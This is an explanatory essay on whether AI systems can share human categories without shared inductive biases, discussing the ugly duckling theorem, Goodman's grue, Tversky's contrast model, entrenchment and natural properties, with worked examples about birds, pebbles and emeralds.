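# Can an AI's learned concepts match human categories without shared inductive biases?

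## What would it mean for an AI and a person to share a category?

To categorise is to treat different things as the same for some purpose. A person does this by calling both a kitchen chair and an office chair a "chair", and a photo program does it by filing pictures under "dog". A learner has to get from the examples it has met to a category that also covers new things. How it does so is an old problem in the philosophy of induction (the study of reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones) and a technical problem in machine learning.

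Several arguments from the two fields show that data alone do not determine categories. A learner has to favour some features or hypotheses before it starts, and a learner that favours others may end up with different categories. It is much less clear that an artificial intelligence must therefore start with human preferences to have human categories.

The question arises for AI because people use human concepts to instruct these systems and set limits on them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) lists prompts and training on human feedback among the ways they do this. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky, Ho and colleagues (2023) treat shared concepts as a precondition for shared values, since what a person can value depends on the concepts they bring to a situation.

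### Ten birds and ten non-birds

Suppose someone shows a learner ten birds (a sparrow, a robin, a pigeon, a crow, a gull, a swallow, a parrot, a finch, a kite and a mallard) and ten things that are not birds (a dog, a cat, a horse, a cow, a trout, a frog, a snake, a lizard, a chair and a bicycle), and tells it which are which. The learner then sees a penguin, a bat and a wooden toy duck with a painted bill and two stick legs, and has to decide whether each is a bird.

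The *category* here is the set of birds. A *feature* is anything about an item that the learner can register and use, such as feathers, flight, weight or colour. The *concept* is whatever the learner takes away from the twenty examples that lets it give an answer for the penguin. This definition is deliberately thin. It is enough for asking whether two learners agree, but some researchers want more from a concept than correct sorting. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, describes the successes and failures of current models as unlike those of any naturally intelligent system, and suggests that the contrast brings out parts of the meaning of "concept" that most earlier work missed.

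If the learner is a neural network (a program with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the outputs fit the examples), each picture it takes in produces a pattern of numbers inside it, called the network's *representation* of the picture. We can treat this pattern as a point in a space with many dimensions, where the sparrow's point might lie close to the finch's and far from the bicycle's.

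Now for the penguin. Each rule in this table fits all twenty examples without a mistake.

| What the learner goes by | Penguin | Bat | Toy duck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows feathers | bird | not a bird | not a bird |
| Flies | not a bird | bird | not a bird |
| Has a beak and two legs | bird | not a bird | bird |

("Hatches from an egg" would not have worked, since the trout hatched from one too.) Nothing in the examples favours one row over another. There are eight ways to answer for three new items, and all eight fit everything the learner has seen.

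A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it settle on one row. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition in 1980: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote it at the start of their own, broader account. "Bias" is not a criticism here. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) stresses that, in this sense, it means only that the learner selects among the conclusions that the data leave open.

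### Three grades of match

Two learners can agree more or less deeply, and it is easy to take a shallow agreement for a deep one.

The weakest grade of sharing is *the same sorting* of cases that the AI and the person have both already seen. A learner that goes by flight and a learner that goes by feathers can agree on all twenty items they have seen, then disagree about a bat, which flies but has no feathers. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, cite a real system with the same problem, an image classifier that had attached the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. Such a classifier makes no mistakes as long as every wolf stands in snow and nothing else does, but it would label a husky on a ski slope a wolf.

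High accuracy on a further test does not establish that an AI and a person share a category either. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) concerns networks trained identically except for the random numbers drawn during training. Such runs generally end in different solutions, and may produce many models that have nearly the same test accuracy but can give different answers for the same input. Since these networks share an architecture, a training procedure and a data set, shared biases do not guarantee agreement on every case, unless one counts the random draws themselves as a bias. This does not contradict the stronger claim that shared biases are necessary, but not sufficient, for a match.

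A deeper grade of sharing is having *the same similarity structure*. Twenty items make 190 pairs, such as gull and mallard or frog and bicycle. An experimenter can ask a person to rate how alike the two items in each pair are, and can measure the distance between a network's representations of the same two items. This gives a list of 190 numbers for each, and the correlation between the lists is one measure of *representational alignment*, the degree to which two systems have the same similarity structure over the same items. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys such work in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning. The approach is appealing partly because it doesn't require knowing which part of one system corresponds to which part of the other. Neuroscientists have used it to compare monkeys, recorded with electrodes,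 and people, recorded with a brain scanner. They found that a region of visual cortex in the two species gave aligned patterns for the same pictures of common objects.

Another grade is *the same extension to new and unusual cases*, such as a penguin, a bat or a toy duck. This grade matters most for instructions, because the person giving an instruction cannot list in advance everything it will have to cover.

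Two learners can match at one of these grades without matching at the others. They might give the same answer to every "is this a bird?" question and still disagree about whether a penguin is more like a mallard or a seal. They can also agree about how similar things are but draw the boundary of a category in different places. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues warn that a correspondence between representations is a clue to what a model does with its concepts but doesn't guarantee that the model uses them as people would.

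People seem able to agree about what resembles what without agreeing about the category. *Symbolic Birds and Ironic Bats* (Forth 2009) describes the Nage, farmers and occasional hunters in central Flores, Indonesia, who count all bats as birds, mostly because bats fly. They consider bats poor examples of birds, though. When Forth asked Nage people to list the birds they knew, they named bats late or left them out, and they remarked that bats have fur, bear live young and (in the case of the big fruit bats) have faces like dogs. An English speaker could accept all of these comparisons and still not count bats as birds. The Nage remarks are not a set of similarity ratings, so the case is only suggestive.

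The Nage phrase for the category means "flying animals", so it seems the category was never the same as the English "bird". Nobody could have distinguished the two using only sparrows and kites, which belong to both. Kalam speakers in Papua New Guinea have one word for flying birds and bats and another for cassowaries, the large flightless birds of the region. The learner that classifies by flight would group these animals the same way.

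A claim that an AI's categories match people's should specify the language and the purpose. Muttenthaler and colleagues report a comparison of 1,010 word meanings across 41 languages, in which number words and kinship terms aligned most closely and words for natural kinds, such as animals, aligned much less. The Nage separate eagles from owls and crows in everyday classification but group all three as "witch birds" when talking about witches, so an AI could match one human grouping without matching another.

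### The argument in four steps

The claim under examination runs as follows.

1. Data alone do not fix categories.
2. So every learner that goes beyond its data needs an inductive bias.
3. Learners with different biases can form different categories.
4. So a match with people requires biases shared with people.

The bird example illustrates step 1 but does not prove it in general. For a general argument, philosophers and theorists appeal to three ideas. According to the ugly duckling theorem, any two things are as alike as any other two if every possible predicate counts equally. Nelson Goodman's artificial predicate "grue" fits all the evidence for "green" but yields different predictions. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no learner does better than another when averaged over all possible problems.

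Adding a bat to the learner's examples of non-birds would eliminate the rule about flight, but other rules would still fit, and some would also fit the next example. Pointing at things and naming them doesn't help either. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues recall a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit in the grass. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part", or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the linguist can observe fits all three.

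Step 2 follows from Mitchell's argument, as *AI Biases as Asymmetries* sets it out, that consistency with the examples is never enough to choose among the generalisations that remain. A learner could avoid bias only by keeping to the list of examples, which adds nothing to the data, and it would then have no answer about the penguin.

Numbers illustrate step 3 more clearly than birds. Suppose two learners are given the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). One can draw only straight lines, so it fits y = x. The other prefers curves and may fit y = x². Both fit the data, but at x = 3 the first predicts 3 and the second predicts 9. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) uses a similar pair of formulas to show that more data can fail to correct a bias. If the truth is a curve, the learner that can draw only lines stays inaccurate however much data it gets.

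The step from 3 to 4 is disputed because "can differ" is weaker than "will differ". The learner that identifies birds by feathers and the learner that identifies them by a beak and two legs have different biases, but they will agree about nearly every living animal and disagree only about cases such as a toy bird. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that only a shared bias would lead two learners to the same category.

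A learner that guessed at random would match a person on the penguin, the bat and the toy duck one time in eight, but on thirty unusual items its chance would be about one in a billion. A reliable match therefore needs an explanation other than luck. A shared bias is one candidate. Another is that the world itself has divisions that any competent learner will find.

Opinions differ widely on whether an AI and a person can share a category. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that human groups on different continents, with different languages and customs, form concepts for the same stable regularities without any common schooling. A one-line dictionary entry is often enough to connect the English word "horse" with its Chinese counterpart. On this view, conveying a concept takes only a small seed, which grows into the intended concept because both parties live in the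 same world. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* takes the opposite view, that careful inspection would reveal differences even between human and machine concepts that seem to coincide.

The evidence from human groups is weaker than it looks. People on different continents share a world, but they also have the same eyes and much the same brain, so we would expect them to agree whether or not step 4 is true. To tell whether the shared world or the shared biology explains their agreement, we need a learner that shares our world but not our biology. Artificial networks are the obvious candidates, though they introduce another complication.

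### What counts as a shared bias

In the narrow sense, a learner's inductive bias lies in the learner and its training procedure, not in the data. *How to Shift Bias* defines bias as all the factors that influence which concept the learner selects, "excluding the input data". For a neural network, these are chiefly the architecture (how its parts connect), the objective (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and the procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers. People choose all of these, but they don't necessarily share the biases they choose. For example, a programmer can restrict a program to learning straight-line relationships while still being able to learn curved ones themselves.

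In the wide sense, data that people selected or labelled for the learner also count. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) comes close to this by including manipulations of the training data among the sources of inductive bias. One such manipulation is data augmentation, in which engineers add altered copies of the training inputs. An engineer who adds a mirror image of every photograph builds in the assumption that swapping left and right doesn't change whether something is a bird.

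The list of twenty examples also reflects decisions of this sort. Someone who already had the concept of a bird chose the examples. If that person had put a penguin among the birds and a bat among the non-birds, the list would have contradicted the rule about flight before the test began, with no change in the learner.

Suppose a network built quite unlike a brain trains on millions of photographs that people took and captioned, and then agrees with people about penguins, bats and toy ducks. If "shared bias" has the narrow sense, and the network's built-in preferences really are unlike ours, step 4 is false. If it has the wide sense, the same result is what we would expect from step 4, since the network picked up human preferences from the captions.

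Both readings have problems. The narrow one leaves out what may be the main way human categories get into machines. The wide one risks making step 4 untestable, because it could count anything that brings a machine into line with people as a shared bias. To avoid this, we have to be able to describe a machine that lacks the shared bias even in the wide sense, such as one with an unfamiliar architecture that learned without labels from cameras nobody had aimed. If that machine came to sort birds as people do, step 4 would be wrong on either reading.

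## Does similarity depend on which features count?

A theorem that the physicist Satosi Watanabe published in 1969 shows that a learner can't classify things by similarity if it measures similarity by counting everything two things have in common. With that measure, the learner in the bird example can't avoid choosing between the three rules by calling the penguin a bird if it is more like the ten birds than the ten non-birds. This method seems to need no prior preference for feathers over flight, because the learner could apparently judge similarity from the animals alone.

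### The ugly duckling theorem

Suppose a learner can register k yes-or-no features. A thing's *profile* is its list of k answers, so there are 2^k possible profiles. A *predicate* is any description built from the features with "and", "or" and "not", such as "flies or has no feathers". Descriptions that are true of exactly the same profiles count as one predicate. A predicate is therefore a choice of "true" or "false" for each of the 2^k profiles, which gives 2^(2^k) predicates.

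The theorem states that any two things with different profiles agree on exactly half of these predicates. (They agree on a predicate if it is true of both or false of both.)

To prove this, we compare a predicate's values at two different profiles. Its value at one doesn't restrict its value at the other, so there are four possible combinations: true and true, true and false, false and true, false and false. For each combination, there are 2^(2^k − 2) ways to fill in the values for the remaining profiles, so the four are equally common. The two things agree in two of the four combinations, and therefore on half of all predicates.

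The bird example had three features: growing feathers, flying, and having a beak and two legs. These give 8 profiles and 256 predicates. A robin has all three features, a penguin lacks only flight, and a bicycle has none. Yet the robin agrees with the penguin on 128 predicates and with the bicycle on 128 as well. A robin and a sparrow have the same profile, so they agree on all 256. Counting every predicate therefore gives only two degrees of similarity, one for things the learner can't tell apart and one for everything else. Watanabe named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's story because, by this count, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

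Three pebbles described by two features, size and colour, show how this happens. A is large and white, B is large and not white, and C is small and not white. On these two features alone, A and B match on size, B and C match on colour, and A and C match on neither, so A and C are the least similar pair. No pebble is small and white, so the 16 predicates fall into pairs that differ only in whether they apply to a small white pebble.

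| Two predicates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "White and not white"; "small and white" | false | false | false |
| "Large and white"; "white" | true | false | false |
| "Large and not white"; "large or white but not both" | false | true | false |
| "Small and not white"; "small" | false | false | true |
| "Large"; "large or white" | true | true | false |
| "Large and white, or small and not white"; "small or white" | true | false | true |
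| "Not white"; "small or not white" | false | true | true |
| "Large or not white"; "large or small" | true | true | true |

Any two of A, B and C have the same entry in four rows, which makes eight predicates.

The tie breaks as soon as some predicates count for more than others. A and B are the closest pair if all the weight is on size, while B and C are the closest if it is all on colour. Even A and C, which differ in both size and colour, become the closest pair if the weight is on the predicate "large and white, or small and not white".

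That last predicate looks contrived, and one might want to count only the simple features. But which features are simple depends on the vocabulary. Call a pebble "matched" if it is large and white, or small and not white. Someone who starts with the words "white" and "matched" can define "large" as "white and matched, or neither", which makes size the contrived notion. In this vocabulary A is white and matched, C is matched but not white, and B is neither. A and B now differ on both basic features, so they are furthest apart. (Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and Goodman's "grue".)

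Even when every predicate counts equally, similarity depends on which features a learner's senses can detect, because those features determine which things it can tell apart. If the learner could also detect a red breast, the robin and the sparrow would go from agreeing on every predicate to agreeing on half of them.

### Plums, lawnmowers and suitcases

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Nelson Goodman (1972) reached much the same result by counting classes. If there are n things in the universe, any two of them belong together to exactly 2^(n−2) classes, because each of the other n − 2 things can be either in or out. With three things, any two share two classes: the class of just those two and the class of all three. Among the twenty items in the bird example, the sparrow shares 262,144 classes with the robin and the same number with the bicycle. This is a quarter of all the classes,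 while Watanabe's figure was a half, because Goodman doesn't count a class that leaves both things out as something they have in common.

Even without odd classes, we can make two things look as similar or as different as we please by changing which features count as relevant. In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin listed what a plum and a lawnmower have in common. Both weigh less than 10,000 kg (and less than 10,001 kg), take up space, and can be dropped. Neither existed ten million years ago, and neither can hear well. We could extend this list forever, and a list of their differences too. This doesn't prove that all pairs are equally alike, because two endless lists give us no totals to compare.

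Goodman thought it more to the point to count only the important shared properties, or to add up their importance, than to count all of them, but he objected that importance is "a highly volatile matter". At an airport check-in, a bystander might judge which suitcases are most alike by shape and colour, the pilot by weight and a passenger by destination. In another of Goodman's examples, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid and a third holds water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person would group the first with the third.

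Goodman also thought that similarity becomes unnecessary once we name the respect in which things are alike. Saying that two suitcases are similar in being bound for Lisbon means only that both are bound for Lisbon. If he is right, similarity can't explain why we group things as we do, because the respect we chose already explains it.

### Which premise should go?

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson (2022) separates the argument's mathematics from what philosophers have added to it. The argument needs three premises.

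1. Any two things that differ at all have a fixed number of possible predicates in common, and each satisfies that same number which the other does not.
2. Every possible predicate corresponds to a property.
3. How much two things resemble each other depends only on how many properties they share and how many each has that the other lacks.

Together these premises imply that any two different things resemble each other to the same degree. Blumson measures resemblance by dividing the number of properties two things share by the number that either has. Pebbles A and B share four (the "true, true" entries in the table), A has four that B lacks, and B has four that A lacks. That gives 4/12, or one third, and the result is the same for every other pair. A raven would be as much like a writing desk as it is like a magpie. Blumson regards this as absurd and asks which premise to give up.

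The absurd result already appears with the pebbles' sixteen predicates, so it doesn't depend on the assumptions needed to extend premise 1 to the infinitely many possible predicates. Those assumptions are, roughly, that "and" and "or" can combine infinitely many predicates at once and that the usual rules for these words still hold. Blumson finds both plausible. For example, "is an odd number of years old" is a short phrase that means the same as "is one year old or three years old or five years old" and so on without end.

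The second option is to deny premise 2 and hold that properties are *sparse*, so that only some predicates correspond to real ones. Many metaphysicians hold this view, and Blumson (2018), in *Two Conceptions of Similarity*, took sparse properties to be the right ones for analysing resemblance. But it is hard to say in logical terms which predicates correspond to real properties. If we keep only the properties that something actually has, we lose "small and white" and "white and not white", but no pebble satisfied those, so every pair still scores one third. If we keep only the most specific predicates, such as "large and white", each pebble has one property and shares it with no other, so every pair scores zero.

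David Armstrong's influential theory lies between these extremes. Armstrong accepts "and" combinations of properties, provided something has them, but rejects "or" combinations and negations. Blumson uses an argument by John Bacon to show that this theory collapses too. Suppose a pebble has two properties, "large" and "round". It then also has "large and round". But "large" is equivalent to "large, or large and round", which is an "or" combination of two properties, so the theory rules it out. Armstrong can avoid this only if "large" and "large and round" are the same property, and by the same reasoning "round" must be that property as well. So each thing has just one property, and different things have nothing in common.

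This doesn't rule out every version of sparse properties, as Blumson grants. A bare list can avoid the absurd result. For example, if "large" and "white" are the only properties, A is more like B than like C. But then we need a reason for putting those two on the list and leaving "matched" off. Such a list is also an extreme weighting, with some predicates weighted one and the rest zero.

Blumson therefore revises premise 3 to give each property a weight. The weights should preserve a difference that the sparse theories were trying to capture. Sharing the property "red and square" makes things more alike than sharing "red" does, and sharing "red or green" makes them less alike. Blumson first tries to build the weights like probabilities. A property's weight is one minus its "peculiarity", and the peculiarity of "A or B", where A and B are incompatible, is the sum of the peculiarities of A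 and B. But if "red" and "green" each had zero peculiarity, "red or green" would too, even though red things and green things differ in colour. So Blumson lets the peculiarity of "A or B" exceed the sum.

Weighting properties still leaves a problem with infinity. A 2 kg object is more like a 3 kg object than a 10 kg object, so some property such as "weighs between 1 and 4 kg" should have a positive weight. Every narrower range then has at least as much weight, and infinitely many of these ranges include both 2 and 3 kg. The total weight of the shared properties is therefore infinite, and the proportion shared is undefined. Blumson admits this but notes that rival theories also have trouble with infinity.

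A further gap is that Blumson's conditions on the weights do not rule out the absurd result. In the pebble example, suppose each predicate's weight is the fraction of the four profiles of which it is false. "Large and white" then gets 3/4, "large" gets 1/2 and "large or white" gets 1/4. These weights meet all the conditions. The properties that A and B share have a total weight of 1, those that only A has total 2, and those that only B has total 2, so the similarity of A and B is 1/(1 + 2 + 2), or one fifth. Every other pair also gets one fifth. Favouring specific predicates over vague ones is therefore not enough. The weights have to favour some features over others, as when size counts for more than colour, and there is no logical reason for them to do so.

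### How people weight features

Many psychologists have described similarity as nearness in a space, and researchers compare a network's representations in the same way. This differs from counting shared properties, but the scale of each axis still determines how much weight its property gets. If we plot the pebbles by size and colour, stretching the colour axis increases the distance between A and B but not the distance between B and C.

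Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned the spatial picture and proposed the *contrast model*. It represents each thing as a set of features, and the similarity of a to b is

θ × (features they share) − α × (features only a has) − β × (features only b has).

Each bracket stands for how much those features stand out, and θ, α and β set how much each part counts. Unlike a distance, the result can depend on the order in which two things are compared. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) reports Tversky's finding that people rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea. The model can produce this asymmetry. Suppose the shared features are worth 10, China's other features 20 and North Korea's other features 5, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 10 − 4 − 4 = 2, while that of China to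 North Korea is 10 − 16 − 1 = −7.

The features have to be chosen before the model can be applied. Tversky acknowledged this and assigned the choice to an earlier process that picks out a limited set of features relevant to the task. He thought a feature gains weight when it helps to sort the objects being compared into groups. In one experiment, people chose the country most like Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%. Tversky's explanation was that the first set drew attention to political systems (Poland and Hungary were communist at the time) and the second to geography.

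Alternatively, some people who would have chosen Sweden may have chosen Norway because it was the most similar option. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists a 2014 replication by Evers and Lakens with a mixed outcome. They found an average effect of 4.75%, but it shrank to 0.41%, which was not statistically significant, once they ruled out this kind of substitution. The Austrian result is therefore weak evidence that context changes the weights.

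Ratings are better evidence because a high score for one pair doesn't lower another's. Medin and colleagues had 63 students rate the similarity of words from 1 to 9. When the pairs appeared separately, sunrise and sunset scored 4.6, below sunrise and sunbeam at 5.2. When all three words appeared together, sunrise and sunset rose to 6.4 and sunrise and sunbeam only to 5.7. The order reversed in just two of the eight sets of this type, but the opposites gained more than the other pair in seven. The researchers think the one difference between two opposites stands out when we see them alone, and a third word brings out what they share.

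Context can change which features people see, as well as how much weight they give them. In another of their experiments, 24 students compared ambiguous drawings with clear ones. One ambiguous drawing could be seen as an object with either three or four prongs, and people tended to see the same number as in the clear drawing beside it. Across all the ambiguous drawings, descriptions that fitted the clear drawing outnumbered those that did not by about three to one.

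Medin and colleagues reach a more moderate conclusion than Goodman. They say that the respects in which people compare things shift, but in regular ways, so a listener can usually understand "X is like Y" without being told the respect. They also reject the charge that similarity is superfluous. If someone tells you that a quagga is like a zebra, you will probably guess that it has hooves, and be less sure about stripes. (They offer this as an intuition, without data.) A statement of likeness can therefore support guesses about unmentioned properties, whereas saying that two things are both bound for Lisbon cannot.

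One of their remarks about method matters more for comparing people with machines. People agree fairly well when they rate similarity, but a critic could say this is because participants and experimenters share a "hidden contract", since both find the same features natural. The agreement may therefore not show that people are detecting something in the objects.

What people find natural is partly learned. Physics novices sort problems by surface features and experts sort them by underlying principles, so training must have changed which problems the experts see as alike. A machine might learn how much weight to give each feature in a similar way, although it would need some way of generalising from its experience.

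### How much the theorem proves

The theorem rules out a notion of similarity that weights all features equally. Any learner, human or machine, that finds a robin more like a penguin than like a bicycle weights some features more than others, whether or not anyone chose those weights.

But the weighting need not be human. When a river slows down, it drops large pebbles before small ones, so A and B tend to come to rest together while C travels on. This sorting depends on size, not colour, whatever anyone prefers. The weighting need not be arbitrary either. Size predicts where a pebble will end up better than colour does, and anyone who tried both would find that out, given a sensible way of learning from the trials. Size is the right feature only for that purpose, though, and a jeweller might have good reason to go by colour.

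The theorem leaves open whether weights are value judgements. Blumson's analysis works whether weights measure how natural a property is, as David Lewis held, or how important it is to someone, as Goodman held. Watanabe came to think that knowledge must merge with evaluation, a view set out in *The Foundations of Cognitive Relativity* (1991), but that conclusion requires further argument.

Different weights can give the same result, which matters for the claim that a match requires shared biases. If size has weight w and colour has weight 1 − w, then A and B score w, B and C score 1 − w, and A and C score zero. Learners with w = 0.6 and w = 0.9 weight the features quite differently, but they rank the three pairs in the same order, as does every learner with w between one half and one. Below one half, the top two pairs change places. Unlike all of these learners, one that put most of its weight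 on "matched" would find A and C the most alike.

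## Why should a learner project "green" and not "grue"?

There was no logical reason to rank the pebble predicate "matched" below "large" or "white", although it looked contrived. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman used a similarly constructed predicate to challenge a more basic idea, that a learner can predict new cases just by expecting them to be like the old ones.

### Green, blue, grue and bleen

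Given a future moment t, a thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody does. The predicate *bleen* swaps the colours. For things that are either green or blue, this gives four cases.

| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

No stone changes colour here. (Some philosophers use a version in which a grue thing is green until t and blue afterwards, but the puzzle is the same.)

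Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds, and all were green. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, compares two arguments. The first starts from the premises that each of these emeralds is green and concludes that all emeralds are green. The second replaces "green" with "grue" throughout. Its premises are also true, because each stone is green and was examined before t. The two arguments have the same form and rest on the same observations, but the first implies that any emerald not examined before t is green, and the second implies that it is blue.

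This differs from David Hume's older problem of why the past should be any guide to the future, which Goodman set aside. Even someone certain that the future will resemble the past has to say in what respect, because if the remaining emeralds are green like the old ones, they are not grue like the old ones. Goodman called the predicates that we may properly extend to new cases *projectible*. The term labels the difference between "green" and "grue" but does not explain it.

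Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time and the definition of "green" doesn't, since that difference depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t". To that speaker, "green" is the word that mentions a time. Speaks points out that this creates a dilemma for any ban on such words. If the ban covers only words that themselves refer to a time, it doesn't exclude "grue", which is a single word like "green". If it covers every word that someone could define by referring to a time, it excludes all words.

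In 1968 the philosopher Richard Swinburne proposed a test that doesn't depend on definitions. He said we should give priority to predicates that we can apply without knowing where or when a thing is, such as "green". Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, argue that his test is both too strict and too lax. "Born in France" fails it, but a random sample is a good guide to what proportion of a group was born in France. And we can build a predicate like "grue" without mentioning time or place. We could describe each of the thousand emeralds in the sample so exactly, by its weight and shape, that no other stone fits. The predicate "fits one of these descriptions or is blue" is then true of every emerald in the sample, and projecting it leads to the conclusion that all other emeralds are blue.

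The pebble example shows how evenly the evidence is balanced between green and blue. If we replace "large" with "green" and "white" with "examined before t", then "grue" takes the place of "matched". Two features give sixteen predicates, and eight of these are true of every emerald examined so far. If we project each of the eight to an emerald that nobody examines before t, two imply that it is green ("green" and "green or examined before t") and two imply that it is blue ("grue" and "blue or examined before t"). Of the other four, two are true of it whatever its colour and two can't be true of it. Watanabe, whose 1986 theorem covers both grue and the ugly duckling, classed them as the type of epistemological relativity that comes from logic and language, one of at least three types.

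### Past use and inherited similarity

Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. People have projected "green" many times and have never projected "grue", so on his view we should project "green" when the two conflict. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, calls this conclusion somewhat pessimistic, because our habits of classification might be an accident of history.

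It is also hard to see how anyone would do the counting. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, asks whether an experiment repeated at home thousands of times a day counts for as much as one that took twenty years to prepare at CERN. Even if we found a way to count, the rule would favour an old theory with many special corrections over a new one that is simple and accurate.

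Entrenchment gives a non-human learner no independent reason to project "green" rather than "grue". A community that had always used "grue" would be as entitled to project it as we are to project "green". A language model trained on human writing could pick up our record of past use along with our words, but it would then agree with us because it had acquired our bias through the data.

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. O. Quine looked further back, to the history of the species. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine concluded that a standard of similarity is "in some sense innate" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*). Without one, all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different, so no animal could form a habit. This is the point of the ugly duckling theorem, applied to behaviour.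 Quine also wrote that where our sense of similarity fits the regularities of nature, it is presumably a product of natural selection (reproduced in *Evolution Quotes*, 2012).

But selection depends only on past outcomes, and until t, an animal that saw grue would eat the same berries and avoid the same snakes as one that saw green. A defender of Quine can answer that seeing grue would require an animal to track time as well as detect colour, and that nothing in our ancestors' lives would have favoured the extra machinery. This is plausible, but it uses biology to support induction, which biology itself depends on, so it will satisfy only those who already trust some inductions.

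Innate similarity also doesn't explain scientists' great success with concepts that nobody could have inherited, such as "quark". Quine expected this limit, and thought that scientists would gradually stop using the everyday notion of similarity as their fields matured.

On Quine's account, learners with different ancestors may group things differently, and each may do well in its own life. Buckner gives the example of birds whose eyes have an extra type of colour-detecting cell. Plumage that looks dull to us may stand out to them, and it may matter in choosing a mate. An artificial network has no ancestors in this sense, though training selects for whatever predicts well. Whether training would give it a sense of similarity like ours depends on how closely its task resembles the ones that shaped us, and on how many ways of grouping things would predict well.

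### Properties that are natural whoever is looking

In 1983 David Lewis attributed the difference between green and grue to the world rather than to the learner. On his view, some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that sharing them makes things really alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, philosophers who use the word this way think the ranking would be the same even if our interests were very different or there were no intelligent life.

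Lewis held that a few properties are perfectly natural and that finding them is largely a job for physics. On his view, other properties are more natural the shorter and simpler their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Theodore Sider objected in 1995 that "green" and "grue" may both need infinitely long definitions in the vocabulary of fundamental physics, which would make them equally natural.

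Unlike entrenchment and innate similarity, naturalness would give strangers a reason to agree. Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne suggest that it is easier to end up with a word for a more natural property. If there are intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, they are much more likely to have a word for triangles than for shapes with three to five sides whose longest side is at most one and a half times as long as the shortest.

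But many everyday categories are not very natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia's list ranks "composed entirely of carbon dioxide molecules" as more natural than "a cappuccino". A machine that found only the most natural properties might share our chemical categories but lack everyday ones like "cappuccino".

It is also unclear whether more natural properties are more projectible. Being electrically charged is presumably more natural than being green, but establishing that all emeralds are charged doesn't seem to take less evidence than establishing that all are green. In the nineteenth century the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that people had been using "jade" for two different minerals, so being jade is less natural than being turquoise. If naturalness determines how far we should generalise, people before Damour should have been more cautious about jade than about turquoise. But nothing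 they knew gave them a reason to treat the two differently, so a learner in their position couldn't have followed this rule.

Shamik Dasgupta raises a further doubt by asking why it should be better to know about natural properties than unnatural ones. Dasgupta invents a rival feature, "graturalness", which grue has to a higher degree than green. If someone defends naturalness by saying that natural properties make things similar, Dasgupta replies that gratural ones make things "grimilar", and asks why similarity matters more. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this strategy is extremely general, and it is unclear whether any claim that something is good for its own sake could survive it.

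Thorn and Schurz rely on less metaphysics and look instead at how a learner samples. Suppose there are 10,000 emeralds, all green, and people examine 1,000 of them, chosen at random, before t. Every emerald in the sample is both green and grue, but only 10% of all the emeralds are grue, because the 9,000 unexamined ones are green and therefore bleen. A random sample is a good guide to a property only if each thing would have had or lacked that property whether or not we picked it. Green meets this condition as long as examining a stone doesn't alter its colour, but grue doesn't, because whether a green stone is grue depends on whether it was examined before t.

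This reasoning should apply to any learner, including one whose senses detect grue and bleen directly. Thorn and Schurz object to a rival theory because it would tell such a learner to project grue. They also allow learners to project highly artificial properties that pass the test, and they find that natural properties are more reliable mainly when the sample is small.

A determined grue speaker would deny that examining a stone leaves it unaltered "in itself", and would say that examination preserves the stone's grueness and changes its greenness. To answer this, Thorn and Schurz rely on a notion of *intrinsic* properties, which depend only on a thing and its parts. Lewis defined "intrinsic" in terms of natural properties. If it can only be defined that way, then naturalness is part of their solution after all.

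### Regions without gaps

Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometrical account of natural properties in 1990. In a *conceptual space*, each axis is a quality, such as hue or size, and each thing is a point. A natural property is a *convex* region, which means that if two points lie in it, so does every point on the straight line between them.

Convexity separates green from grue in a space with two axes, one for the wavelength of a stone's light and one for the date when someone first examines it. Wavelengths above 500 nanometres count as green and those below as blue. A stone of 530 nanometres first examined two days before t is grue, and so is a stone of 470 nanometres first examined ten days after t. A quarter of the way along the line from the first stone to the second is a stone of 515 nanometres first examined one day after t. This stone is bleen because it is green and first examined after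 t, so the grue region isn't convex. The green region is convex because every point between two green points is also above 500 nanometres.

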